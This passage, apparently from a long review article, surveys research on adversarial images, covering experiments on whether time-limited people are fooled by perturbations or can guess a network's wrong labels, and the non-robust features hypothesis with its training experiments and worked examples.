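The last column matters more, because almost any visible disturbance could make people do worse than on clean images. Its counts alone are only moderately convincing. If perturbed and flipped images were equally hard, each person would be about as likely to do worse on one as on the other, and at least 22 of 35 people would do worse on the perturbed images about 9% of the time. The chance is about 8% for at least 16 of 24 people and about 1% for at least 23 of 32. Averages over all trials give stronger evidence, with p < 0.001 for dogs and cats and for broccoli and cabbage, and p = 0.05 for spiders and snakes. Spiders and snakes showed the strongest pull in the false condition but the weakest difference from the flipped control.

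In the false condition, people answered fastest for spiders and snakes, where the bias was strongest, and slowest for broccoli and cabbage, where it was weakest. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, but the same pattern appeared within the pairs. When Elsayed and colleagues divided the answers into thirds by speed, the bias was significant among the fast answers but not the slow ones. They took a fast answer as a sign of confidence. Alternatively, slower answers may have given the brain more time to correct a first impression.

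When the correct answer was one of the choices, people took longer on average to respond to perturbed images than to clean or flipped ones in every pair, though only two of these comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers suggested that features of the true class and the target class were competing.

### How large the effect was, and what the flip leaves open

The perturbations affected people much less than networks. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with the same number of participants as this one (38), the same number of people seeing each pair, and the same ε (32). They estimate that people's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher on perturbed images than on flipped ones. The 2018 perturbed images fooled most of the networks far more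 often, and even networks that weren't used to make the images gave at least 57% of them the target label.

The effect was much larger for some pictures. The slides for a talk on the study, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (2018), include a photograph of a dog. Two of the seven people who saw the clean version called it a cat, as did all seven who saw the perturbed version and one of the six who saw the flipped version. The researchers chose this picture as an illustration, and few people judged each version, so the result is weak evidence about a typical image.

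The perturbations were also visible, because the researchers thought a smaller change was less likely to affect people. They had compressed the photographs into the range from 40 to 215 to leave room for the perturbation, so a change of 32 was about 18% of that range. The experiment therefore does not show whether people respond to the much fainter changes that first made adversarial images famous. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that a smaller ε would work, and their 2023 follow-up tested values from 2 to 16.

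Flipping the perturbation leaves open another explanation, that the flipped version might do less harm simply because it covers less of the cat's face. A perturbation computed for a particular photograph tends to follow the photograph's contents. Elsayed and colleagues noticed, without testing it, that their perturbations broke up some object edges and strengthened others, altered textures, and used dark areas, where a small change is easier to see. Turned upside down, the pattern no longer lines up with the object, and part of it may fall on the background.

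Veerabadran and colleagues later raised this objection themselves. In a version of the dog and cat task without a time limit, people still misclassified 13.5% of perturbed images, compared with 8.9% of controls. They accepted that some of the original effect might come from perturbations hiding the features that distinguish cats from dogs. However, hidden features cannot easily explain the false condition, because an aeroplane has no cat or dog features to hide.

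### Why people recover when they look longer

In one example, four of six people called a perturbed spider a snake after the brief exposure. Thirteen people later examined the same picture in an email survey with no time limit, and none of them called it a snake. Elsayed and colleagues reported that the true class remained obvious on longer viewing for most of their images.

They offered two possible explanations for this recovery. The first is that the brain's initial forward pass may produce a wrong impression, which feedback from later areas then corrects. If so, engineers might make networks more robust by adding similar feedback connections.

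In the second reading, people with unlimited time are still vulnerable, but to different perturbations. An attack computed on networks that only pass signals forward may exploit only the weaknesses of that forward pass, not those of the whole system. Perturbations computed on a network built more like the brain could then fool people however long they look.

The experiment cannot distinguish between these readings because all ten networks were forward-only. A better test would compute perturbations against networks with feedback and show them to people without a time limit. If those perturbations also failed to mislead people, the first reading would gain support. Veerabadran and colleagues cite several later studies in which networks with feedback resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. These results fit the first reading but do not show whether the same mechanism protects people.

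A simpler possible cause of the recovery is that people with more time can move their eyes, see each part of the picture in sharp detail and gather more evidence for the true class. The time limit reduces all of this along with feedback, and the researchers did not record brain activity to see which change mattered. One reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper suggested measuring performance at longer and shorter exposures, which would at least show how quickly the effect fades.

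The 2023 follow-up reported a small bias even without a time limit, in tasks where the original class did not determine the answer. A correct answer after a long look therefore doesn't prove that the bias is gone.

### Whether the perturbation changed the true class

If a perturbation turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a person who answers "dog" is correct. Elsayed and colleagues replied that people without a time limit generally still gave the original class, so the class had not changed and the hurried viewers were wrong. This standard uses a person's considered judgement to determine whether their first impression was an error.

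The standard fails when a picture misleads people even with unlimited viewing time. The researchers had one such picture, a perturbed photograph of a cat that looked like a dog even on long viewing. They did not use it in the experiment and noted that the clean photograph already looked somewhat like a dog. The earlier version of the paper left open whether the altered picture was objectively a dog or a cat that fooled people.

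The fact that the camera photographed a cat doesn't settle what the altered image shows, because that image is no longer a photograph of any real animal. The published paper concluded that fooling people who have no time limit will require a better standard of truth than labels from human viewers. The earlier version suggested moving to tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematical questions, where a majority of people can be wrong.

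## Can people guess the label a machine gave? (2018–2020)

Elsayed and colleagues hurried their viewers so that even a slight effect of a perturbation would show up as mistakes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people as much time as they wanted. They described "a machine that can look at a picture and tell us what it is", explained that it sometimes gave surprising answers, and asked people to guess its answer for each picture. The task tests whether people can identify the class that a network responds to, and someone can do well at it without being misled by the pictures.

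The psychologists Zhou and Firestone were responding to Nguyen and colleagues, who had called their fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing them on viewers. Zhou and Firestone took all their images from attacks designed only to fool networks, whereas Elsayed and colleagues had built a model of the eye's blur into their attack.

### "Think like a machine"

Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments on five sets of images. They recruited 200 people online for each of the first seven experiments and 400 for the last. They excluded anyone who did not finish or whose median response took less than a second, and report that these exclusions did not affect any result.

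The first four experiments used 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' indirectly encoded fooling images, which have regular shapes and repeated elements. AlexNet had given them labels such as "pinwheel" and "bagel". In the first experiment, people saw each image with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and a majority chose it for 45 of the 48 images.

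A random alternative, or foil, can be easy to reject. Zhou and Firestone pointed out that someone might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob only because bagels are that colour. In their second experiment, they therefore asked people to choose between the network's top two labels, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". People still preferred the top label for 71% of the images. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people could pick up "deeper features" than a shared colour.

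The third experiment displayed all 48 labels at once. The machine's label was among people's five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The fourth used the same images and labels but didn't mention the machine. People were asked "What is this?" and told to pick a label if they had to. The results were almost the same, which suggests that people in the other versions may also have chosen the label the picture most resembled, without reasoning about machines.

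The other four experiments used different kinds of adversarial image:

- **Television static.** People saw eight of Nguyen and colleagues' directly encoded images together. Each trial gave a label, such as "robin", with five photographs of robins, and people picked the image that matched it best.
- **Perturbed digits.** People saw 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered, in up to 14% of their pixels, so that a network misread them. The designers of the attack had concluded that people could not perceive the changes, because viewers still gave the original digit. Zhou and Firestone asked which other digit the machine had seen.
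- **Corner patches.** People saw 22 photographs with Karmon and colleagues' small patches in the bottom right corner. They chose between the machine's label and a random one, with five example photographs for each.
- **3D objects.** People saw Athalye and colleagues' recoloured objects, such as an orange that a network labelled a power drill. Each person saw 53 of the 106 objects, from three angles each, and chose between two labels as in the patch experiment.

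### Two measures of agreement

Zhou and Firestone reported the average rate of agreement only for their first experiment. For all eight experiments, they reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance. This share ranged from 81% to 98%, and they described the first experiment's result as "surprisingly universal agreement".

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure gives little idea of how much people agree with the machine. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels on 48 images matches the machine once on average. A person with two matches therefore counted as above chance, just like a person with 48. Half of those with exactly one match also counted as above chance.

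Dujmović and colleagues calculated what the measure would be if participants wore blindfolds. About 26% would match the machine at least twice and 37% exactly once, so the measure would be 26% plus half of 37%, or about 45%. When participants could see the images, it was 88% and 90% in the two 48-label experiments, but none of the 335 participants agreed with the machine on half or more of the images.

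Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as mean agreement, which is the percentage of images on which a person matches the machine, averaged over people:

| Images | What people chose from | People analysed | Share of people above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
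| Fooling images | 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | Eight images for each label | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits | Nine digits | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Corner patches | Machine's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

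Firestone reviewed this critique for the journal *eLife*, which published his signed review with the replies of Dujmović and colleagues. He compared the dispute to one about a diet, where showing that 95% of dieters lost some weight would refute the claim that the diet is totally ineffective, even without showing how much they lost. In the same way, he argued, the share of people who scored above chance could refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable. He added that a baseline of 45% made a result of 88% more impressive, since readers would probably have assumed a baseline of 50%.

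Both arguments are sound, because the two measures capture different things. The share above chance is good at detecting whether people have any information, but it approaches its maximum even when they have very little. If each person had a 5% chance of matching the machine on each of the 48 images, the measure would be about 81%, and at 10% it would be about 98%. It therefore can't distinguish slight insight from considerable insight, and "universal agreement" is a misleading name for what it shows.

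Mean agreement also depends heavily on the number of options. The same partial knowledge could produce both 74% agreement with two labels and 10% with 48. Suppose that half of the images contain a cue that rules out all but six of the 48 labels, and that the other half tell people nothing. People who guess among the remaining labels would match the machine about 72% of the time when choosing between its label and one random alternative, and about 9% of the time when choosing from all 48. Firestone also noted that people often answered the 48-label version within a few seconds, too quickly to have read every label.

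Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with the network varied from image to image. People agreed strongly with it on a few, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chainlink fence. Other images had some features of the object named, such as the repeated rectangles in "computer keyboard". In the third experiment, the machine's label was people's most common answer for only a quarter of the images, and it ranked ninth on average. In the "What is this?" version, agreement was significantly above chance for 27 of the 48 images. Dujmović and colleagues took this to mean that a subset of the images accounted for most of the agreement, while Firestone objected that 27 out of 48 is a majority.

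*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that uses the same public data, applies a stricter test by counting the people who were individually distinguishable from guessers. In the first experiment, 81.2% were, but only 31.3% were when the alternative was the machine's second choice. In the static experiment, the figure was 8.4%. This exaggerates how poorly people did, because there were only eight trials and a person needed five matches to pass, which about one guesser in 800 would achieve.

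The post also describes a possible flaw in the static experiment. All eight images stayed available on every trial, so people could rule out those they had already matched to earlier labels. This could help explain why accuracy rose from about 23% on the first trial to 35% on the last, according to the post's fitted line. Zhou and Firestone thought accuracy rose because people were becoming more familiar with such images. Elimination can't explain the whole result, because someone who pairs eight labels with eight images at random still gets only one right on average, or 12.5%. Accuracy was also already above that level on the first trial, when nobody could rule anything out.

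The evidence from the digits is weaker. Mean agreement was less than five percentage points above chance, and according to the post, people answered "8" far more often than any other digit, whatever label the machine gave. An "8" given out of habit matches the machine's label whenever that label is 8, even if the person learned nothing from the perturbation.

### Changing the labels and the images

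Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with 200 people in each, to find out where the agreement came from.

The first experiment tested whether people's agreement with the machine depended on the other labels offered. People saw ten of the 48 fooling images and chose from four labels for each, so chance was 25%. One group saw the machine's label with three random ones. The other saw it with three that the researchers thought fitted the picture equally well. For example, the network labels an image containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". The competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all objects that can show a similar shape. Mean agreement with the machine was 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with competing ones.

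Dujmović and colleagues argued that the choice of foils should not affect people who could tell what the network had detected, since the network was more than 99% confident with all 999 other labels available. They concluded that people were using features shared by many classes to rule out unlikely answers. They also thought that using the network's second-ranked label as the foil had been a poor test of this, because when a network is that confident in one label, the second isn't necessarily the one people would find most tempting.

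In his review, Firestone called the design close to "double-dipping", because the researchers had picked labels that seemed to them to fit and then found that other people agreed. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged the risk, but replied that they had excluded labels close in meaning to the machine's, such as "basketball" for an image labelled "baseball", and that the important result was the drop between the two groups.

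Firestone's criticism limits what the 28.5% can show. If researchers pick three foils that fit a picture as well as the machine's label does, agreement near 25% is almost guaranteed. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how people would do with all 1,000 labels, and Dujmović and colleagues did not claim it was. However, they were able to find good rival labels for these images, which shows that the pictures did not suggest only one class to people. Results from the random-label group confirmed Zhou and Firestone's basic finding with new participants.

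The second experiment varied which fooling image represented each class. Nguyen and colleagues had produced five for each class, and the network was equally confident about all those that Dujmović and colleagues used. In a preliminary study, 100 people picked the images most and least like a member of each class. New participants then saw either the best or the worst image for each of ten classes, with three random foils. Agreement was well above the 25% chance level for the best images and significantly below it for the worst. One image labelled "tile roof" had produced 75% agreement, and another with the same label about 17%.

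Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people and networks represent tile roofs differently, even if they agree on the label for one image. Firestone replied that he and Zhou had expected attacks to produce some images that people can decipher and some that they can't, and that it was no surprise that people could tell the two kinds apart. But the network's confidence did not fall when the features that people look for were weak or missing, so it can't have depended on them.

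The third experiment compared images made to fool ImageNet networks with images made to fool networks trained on MNIST digits. People chose from ten labels, so chance was 10%. They agreed with the network's label about 26% of the time for the ImageNet images. For the digit images, agreement was 13.5% with indirect encoding, which was significantly above chance, and 10.4% with direct encoding, which was not. The 13.5% may be partly due to habit, because people favoured the answers "0" and "1" regardless of the image.

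*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), a conference paper by the same three researchers, reports an earlier version of this comparison, in which agreement varied widely from image to image. It ranged from about 5% to 59% for the indirectly encoded ImageNet images and from about 3% to 53% for the static images.

In the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new sets of static images for two networks, AlexNet and the later ResNet-18. They started with random pixels and repeatedly followed the network's gradient until its confidence in the target class exceeded 99%. People saw three of these images alongside photographs of a class and tried to pick the image that matched. They performed at the chance level of 33.3% for both sets, and did not do significantly better than chance on any single image.

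Firestone considered this the most interesting of the experiments and accepted that it showed performance at chance. Agreement had been more than twice the chance level for Nguyen and colleagues' static images, and the difference probably reflects how the images were made. Zhou and Firestone had noticed that many of the evolved images contain a small, often central "object" if one looks closely. The gradient method may not produce anything similar. Firestone suggested that the new patterns might be too fine for people to see, but this explanation was also disputed.

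The fifth experiment tested whether people agree more with networks' labels when different networks give the same label. From 10,000 fooling images, Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. Agreement was again well above the chance level of 25% with random foils, but slightly and significantly below chance with competing foils. This time, the researchers based the competing labels on names that 20 other people gave the images without any options to choose from. This reduced the researchers' influence on the labels, but it also set the machine's label against people's first impressions. People agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they did see something in the images, but often not the class that the networks assigned.

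### The "knowable noise" conjecture

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone would see a gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' perturbed panda, even in a forced choice. For stronger perturbations they proposed a general rule, which they called the "knowable noise" conjecture. According to this rule, an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class, as long as three conditions hold:

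1. The attack produces noise that a physical sensor, such as the eye, can register.
2. The adversarial image is robust and transferable, so it continues to work after changes such as rotation or rescaling, and on other systems.
3. The system under attack recognises a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

The second condition links the conjecture to the explanation of why some patches look like their targets. If patterns that fool many networks depend on what those networks have all learned about a class, people may have learned it too.

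Dujmović and colleagues did not design their experiments around the three conditions, and most of the experiments do not test the conjecture properly. The digit networks do not meet the third condition because they recognise only ten kinds of image. The new static images may not meet the second, since Dujmović and colleagues do not report whether the images fooled any network other than the one they attacked. The comparison of best and worst images deliberately used extremes, so it provides little evidence of what the attack tends to produce.

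The images that fooled ten networks come closest to testing the conjecture, although Dujmović and colleagues did not report whether the images still fooled the networks after being rotated or rescaled. When the alternatives were random labels, people chose the networks' label much more often than chance, as the conjecture predicts. They preferred other labels when the alternatives were chosen to compete with the networks' label, but this contradicts the conjecture only if "resemble" means that an image looks more like its target than like anything else. Dujmović and colleagues had also removed any images that plainly showed their class, which worked against Zhou and Firestone. Those images are the clearest cases of resemblance, and an attack that often produces them would support the conjecture.

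A fairer test would show people a random sample of the images that a robust, transferable attack produces. Zhou and Firestone's sample of fooling images did not meet this standard either. Firestone called it unbiased because he and Zhou had used the images that Nguyen and colleagues displayed in their paper, but researchers don't usually pick illustrations at random.

The conjecture is also hard to refute as stated, because Zhou and Firestone do not say how often images must resemble their targets for an attack to "tend" to produce them, or how accurate a network must be to match people. The most promising counterexample may be the toaster patch that Brown and colleagues disguised as a peace sign, which was clearly visible and kept much of its effect. But nobody in these experiments asked viewers whether they could still find a toaster in it.

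### Looking like a bagel and looking to be one

Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that anyone could easily name the target classes without some idea of the options. In the preprint of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), they concluded that human intuition was "a far more reliable guide" to a machine's mistakes than people had imagined, but they dropped "far" from the published version.

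Dujmović and colleagues agreed that the results contradict any claim that all adversarial images are completely uninterpretable, but pointed out that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that it is possible to produce such images, and had noticed that some were recognisable once a person knew the label. Dujmović and colleagues disputed the further suggestion that people and networks recognise objects in similar ways. In the review, Firestone said that he and Zhou had also believed that people were making educated guesses from visible features. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the paper's remark about "deeper features" implied the opposite.

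The evidence supports a modest version of Zhou and Firestone's claim. Many classes share colours and curvature, but a cue that makes "volcano" more likely than most other labels still carries information about the class, and people can see it. Agreement between people and the network does not show that both used the same cue. Someone might choose "volcano" because of the orange curve while the network responds to fine texture along its edge. Testing this would require removing the curve and checking whether the network's label changed, which neither group did.

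Zhou and Firestone also distinguished looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but nobody thinks it is one. In the same way, the golden blob looks more like a bagel than a baseball, but it doesn't look to be a bagel. An ordinary classifier's output can't show this difference, because it must divide all its confidence among the labels it has. People in the forced-choice tasks were similarly limited to the labels they were offered. On this view, a fooling image may seem to reveal a strange mistake partly because the network has no option for "none of these".

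People's confidence ratings are hard to compare with networks' confidence scores. In Dujmović and colleagues' conference paper, people rated their confidence in their answers far below the networks' 99.6%. But a person may give a low rating because none of the labels fits well, whereas a network's score reflects only how far one label is ahead of the others.

The distinction explains less about images that contain a real object. The network that labelled an orange a power drill had "orange" among its possible labels. People who looked at the same object picked "power drill" as the machine's answer modestly more often than chance, but neither of the two labels they chose between named the orange.

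## The non-robust features hypothesis and its experiments (2019)

People who can guess a network's wrong label have perceived something about the class it names, but their guesses don't explain why the network responds to such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the patterns are useful for predicting the labels of ordinary photographs, including ones the network has never seen. Training for accuracy therefore favors learning them as much as learning ears or tails. An adversarial perturbation reverses some of these patterns so that they indicate another class. Most earlier explanations attributed the resulting mistakes to a fault in what the network learned, but this hypothesis attributes them to patterns it learned correctly.

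### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions apply to a task with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. It could measure how furry the picture looks, or be a weighted sum of pixel values that nobody has a word for. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over ordinary images, which makes features comparable.

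A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature agrees with the label on average. After the rescaling, the product's average cannot exceed 1.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still agrees with the label after the most harmful permitted change δ to each image:

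E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore make the feature indicate the wrong class, on average, by making the worst permitted change to each image.

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sign of the total as its label. Standard training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the label, even if a perturbation could reverse the feature's correlation with it. Adversarial training reduces the weight of non-robust features because a perturbation reverses their correlation with the label.

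Human judgement enters these formulas only through the set of permitted changes, which researchers usually choose so that the changes look harmless. Suppose photographs of one class contain faint stripes, four steps strong on the 0–255 scale. With an ℓ∞ limit of eight steps, a perturbation can erase the stripes and draw the opposite pattern, so they are non-robust whether or not anyone can see them. A black and white bar code printed across each photograph to encode its class would be a robust feature, though hardly anyone could read it. Raising the limit can turn a robust feature into a non-robust one without changing how it looks.

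Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features in their abstract as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". Later writers often treat this as part of the hypothesis. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), for instance, summarises it as a division between human-perceptible robust features and human-imperceptible non-robust ones. But the definitions don't imply that people can't perceive or understand non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues tested only networks.

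### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already used a small mathematical example to show why an accurate classifier might have to use non-robust features. The inputs are lists of numbers rather than pictures. The first number equals the label y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time. The others are random, with a variance of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. The example works for any large quantity of these weak numbers, and with 10,000 of them, a mean of 0.03 × y is enough.

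The sign of a single weak number matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03 × y but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

Suppose a perturbation may change each number by up to 0.06. If it shifts every weak number by that amount against the label, the mean of their average becomes −0.03 × y, which is three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. Accuracy drops from 99.9% to about 0.1%, although each weak number has moved by only 6% of its standard deviation. The first number is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only that number keeps its 95% accuracy.

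The definitions give the same result. The first number has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the perturbation reduces it to 0.84. The average of the weak numbers, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of about 0.95, and the perturbation reduces it to −0.95. The non-robust feature is therefore slightly more useful on ordinary inputs, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on it more.

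Collecting more data doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier in this example has an error rate of e on ordinary inputs, its accuracy on perturbed inputs is at most 19 × e. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can therefore reach at most 19% on perturbed inputs, and one with 99.9% can reach at most 1.9%.

The reason is that a classifier can correctly label the 5% of inputs whose first number is wrong only by following the weak numbers when they disagree with the first. But an attack creates the same disagreement in the other 95% of inputs, where the first number is right and the shifted weak numbers are wrong. A classifier can't distinguish the two cases, and the second is 95/5 = 19 times as common.

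Tsipras and colleagues also prove that adversarial training achieves the robustness that is possible here. If the weak numbers have a slightly larger mean of 0.04 × y, a standard support vector machine (a common type of linear classifier) is over 99% accurate on ordinary inputs and under 1% accurate on perturbed ones. With adversarial training, it is 95% accurate on both.

The example itself rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust, so it can't show that no such classifier exists for photographs. People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognise objects well and small perturbations rarely mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people naturally ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, standard training may not find it. Ilyas and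 colleagues give a simple two-dimensional example where this happens.

To check this on real data, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored every pixel whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. A standard classifier trained on only the more strongly related pixels was robust without adversarial training. Adding more weakly related pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

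### Filtering a training set through a robust model

Selecting pixels works for digits, but no single pixel of a photograph corresponds to fur or an ear. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used a robust model to decide which features to keep. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, frog and ship. For each training image, they made a replacement as follows:

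1. They passed the image through a robust model and recorded the values in its last layer before the class scores. The scores are weighted sums of these values, so the values are the features that the model uses.
2. They picked another training image at random, regardless of its class.
3. They altered this second image in 1,000 small gradient steps, so that its values in the robust model came as close as possible to the recorded ones.
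4. They stored the result with the label of the original image.

Suppose the original image shows a ship and the random one a horse. The altered horse image comes to resemble the ship in the features that the robust model detects. It may keep non-robust features of the horse, but these are unrelated to the label "ship" because the starting image could have come from any class. A new network therefore gains nothing by learning them. This assumes that matching the recorded values does not change other features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

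They then trained a new network on the replacement set by standard training and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard model in place of the robust one. Perturbation sizes in the table are ℓ2 lengths, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image, would change each value by about 2.3 on a 0-to-255 scale.

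| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Made with the robust model | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Made with the standard model | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The new network, trained on the images made with the robust model, gained much of that model's robustness, although it was never trained on perturbed images. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the images don't simply encode the weights of one model. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a later reply to commentators, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concluded that the training images must play a part in making networks fragile. If the usual components of training were enough to make any network fragile, the new network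 would have been fragile too.

The control also shows that a network can learn from training images that look little like their labels. Pictures made with the standard model still looked mostly like their random starting images, so a picture of a horse might be labelled "ship". A network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

Robustness transferred only partly. At ε = 0.25, the new network's accuracy was 77.3% on the images it had trained on, 62.5% on test images altered in the same way, and about 48% on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the usual drop on unseen images and partly to the difference between altered and ordinary photographs. Larger perturbations removed most of the benefit. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment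 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 and found 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. Such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the largest in the table.

### Training on perturbations under the wrong labels

Filtering shows that a network becomes more robust when certain patterns no longer predict the label. To test whether fragile patterns are enough to teach a network the classes, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, as far as possible, only the perturbation was connected to the label:

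1. They trained a standard network on the original images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class.
3. They perturbed the image towards the target in 100 gradient steps, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
4. They replaced the true label with the target.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed, relabelled images.
6. They tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

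A photo of a dog perturbed towards "frog" still looks like a dog, so its new label, "frog", looks wrong to a person. Images like this appear throughout the new network's training, and the test then measures how often the network classifies real photos of frogs as frogs.

The researchers chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, every class was equally likely for every image, including the image's own class, so knowing that a picture showed a dog gave no hint of its new label. With fixed targets, images from each class were labeled with the next class on the list, so dogs were labeled "frog" and frogs were labeled "horse".

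"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. It limited the change to each image to an ℓ2 length of 3, or about 2 steps out of 255 per value if the images measure 224 × 224 pixels.

| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
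| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets as labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets as labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The 11% baseline may be too low, because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes in Restricted ImageNet. If the test set has similar proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right more than half the time. But the relabelled training sets don't favour that answer, because random targets make all labels about equally common and fixed targets give the dogs' large share to another class. On a separately collected CIFAR-10 test set, the networks trained with random and fixed targets scored 55% and 44%, so the result does not depend on one set of test photographs.

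Engstrom and colleagues explain why these results count against the idea that perturbations exploit only defects. Suppose the first network gave weight to a pattern that happened to fit its training images but has no relation to frogs in general. A perturbation could use this pattern to produce the label "frog". A second network trained on the perturbed images would learn the pattern and do no better than chance on ordinary photographs, where the pattern predicts nothing. Since the second network did much better than chance, the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs.

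This is hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's view that strong adversarial examples result from overfitting. However, Engstrom and colleagues say they never claimed that every adversarial image works through useful features, and accept that some may exploit defects. They claim that repairing the defects would not be enough, because a network trained for accuracy would still learn the fragile patterns.

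Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and again found accuracy well above chance. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, applied the random-target version to five sets of medical images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4. The new networks did better than chance on all five. Accuracy averaged over classes was 59.2% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). Mouton and colleagues expect that the perturbed images would look unchanged but mislabelled to a radiologist, but they did not ask any radiologists.

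They also found that these features are useful only under limited conditions. On ordinary tissue slides, a standard model was 88.6% accurate and a robust one 76.1%. When blur, noise and similar corruptions degraded the slides, the standard model's accuracy fell to 24.9% and the robust model's to 45.8%. Corruption also reversed the ranking on most of the other sets, though not on the pneumonia set. This is consistent with the definition of usefulness, which is how well a feature predicts labels on one particular distribution of images. A feature can be very useful on that distribution and fail when the camera or scanner changes.

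### Why fixed targets give the stronger test

When the targets are random, the new network might also learn from small shifts in robust features. A perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can move it slightly towards the target.

Engstrom and colleagues give an example with one robust feature, which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation that can change it by 0.1. Each image is given a random new label, +1 for "cat" or −1 for "dog", so the average product of feature and label starts at 0. Perturbing each image towards its new label raises this average to 0.1. A network that learns from this weak signal learns the ordinary, robust difference between cats and dogs, and could then classify unaltered photographs correctly. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, and Ilyas and colleagues report, based on his work, that it can account for a small amount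 of the accuracy on the random-target set.

With fixed targets, every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog is labeled "cat". The perturbation moves a cat's robust feature only from 1 to 0.9, while its label is −1, so the product of feature and label averages −0.9. Robust features therefore predict the training labels very well, but the correlation is reversed on the test set. A network that relied on them alone would label every unaltered cat a dog and every unaltered dog a cat. In CIFAR-10, it would assign every photograph to the next class on the list.

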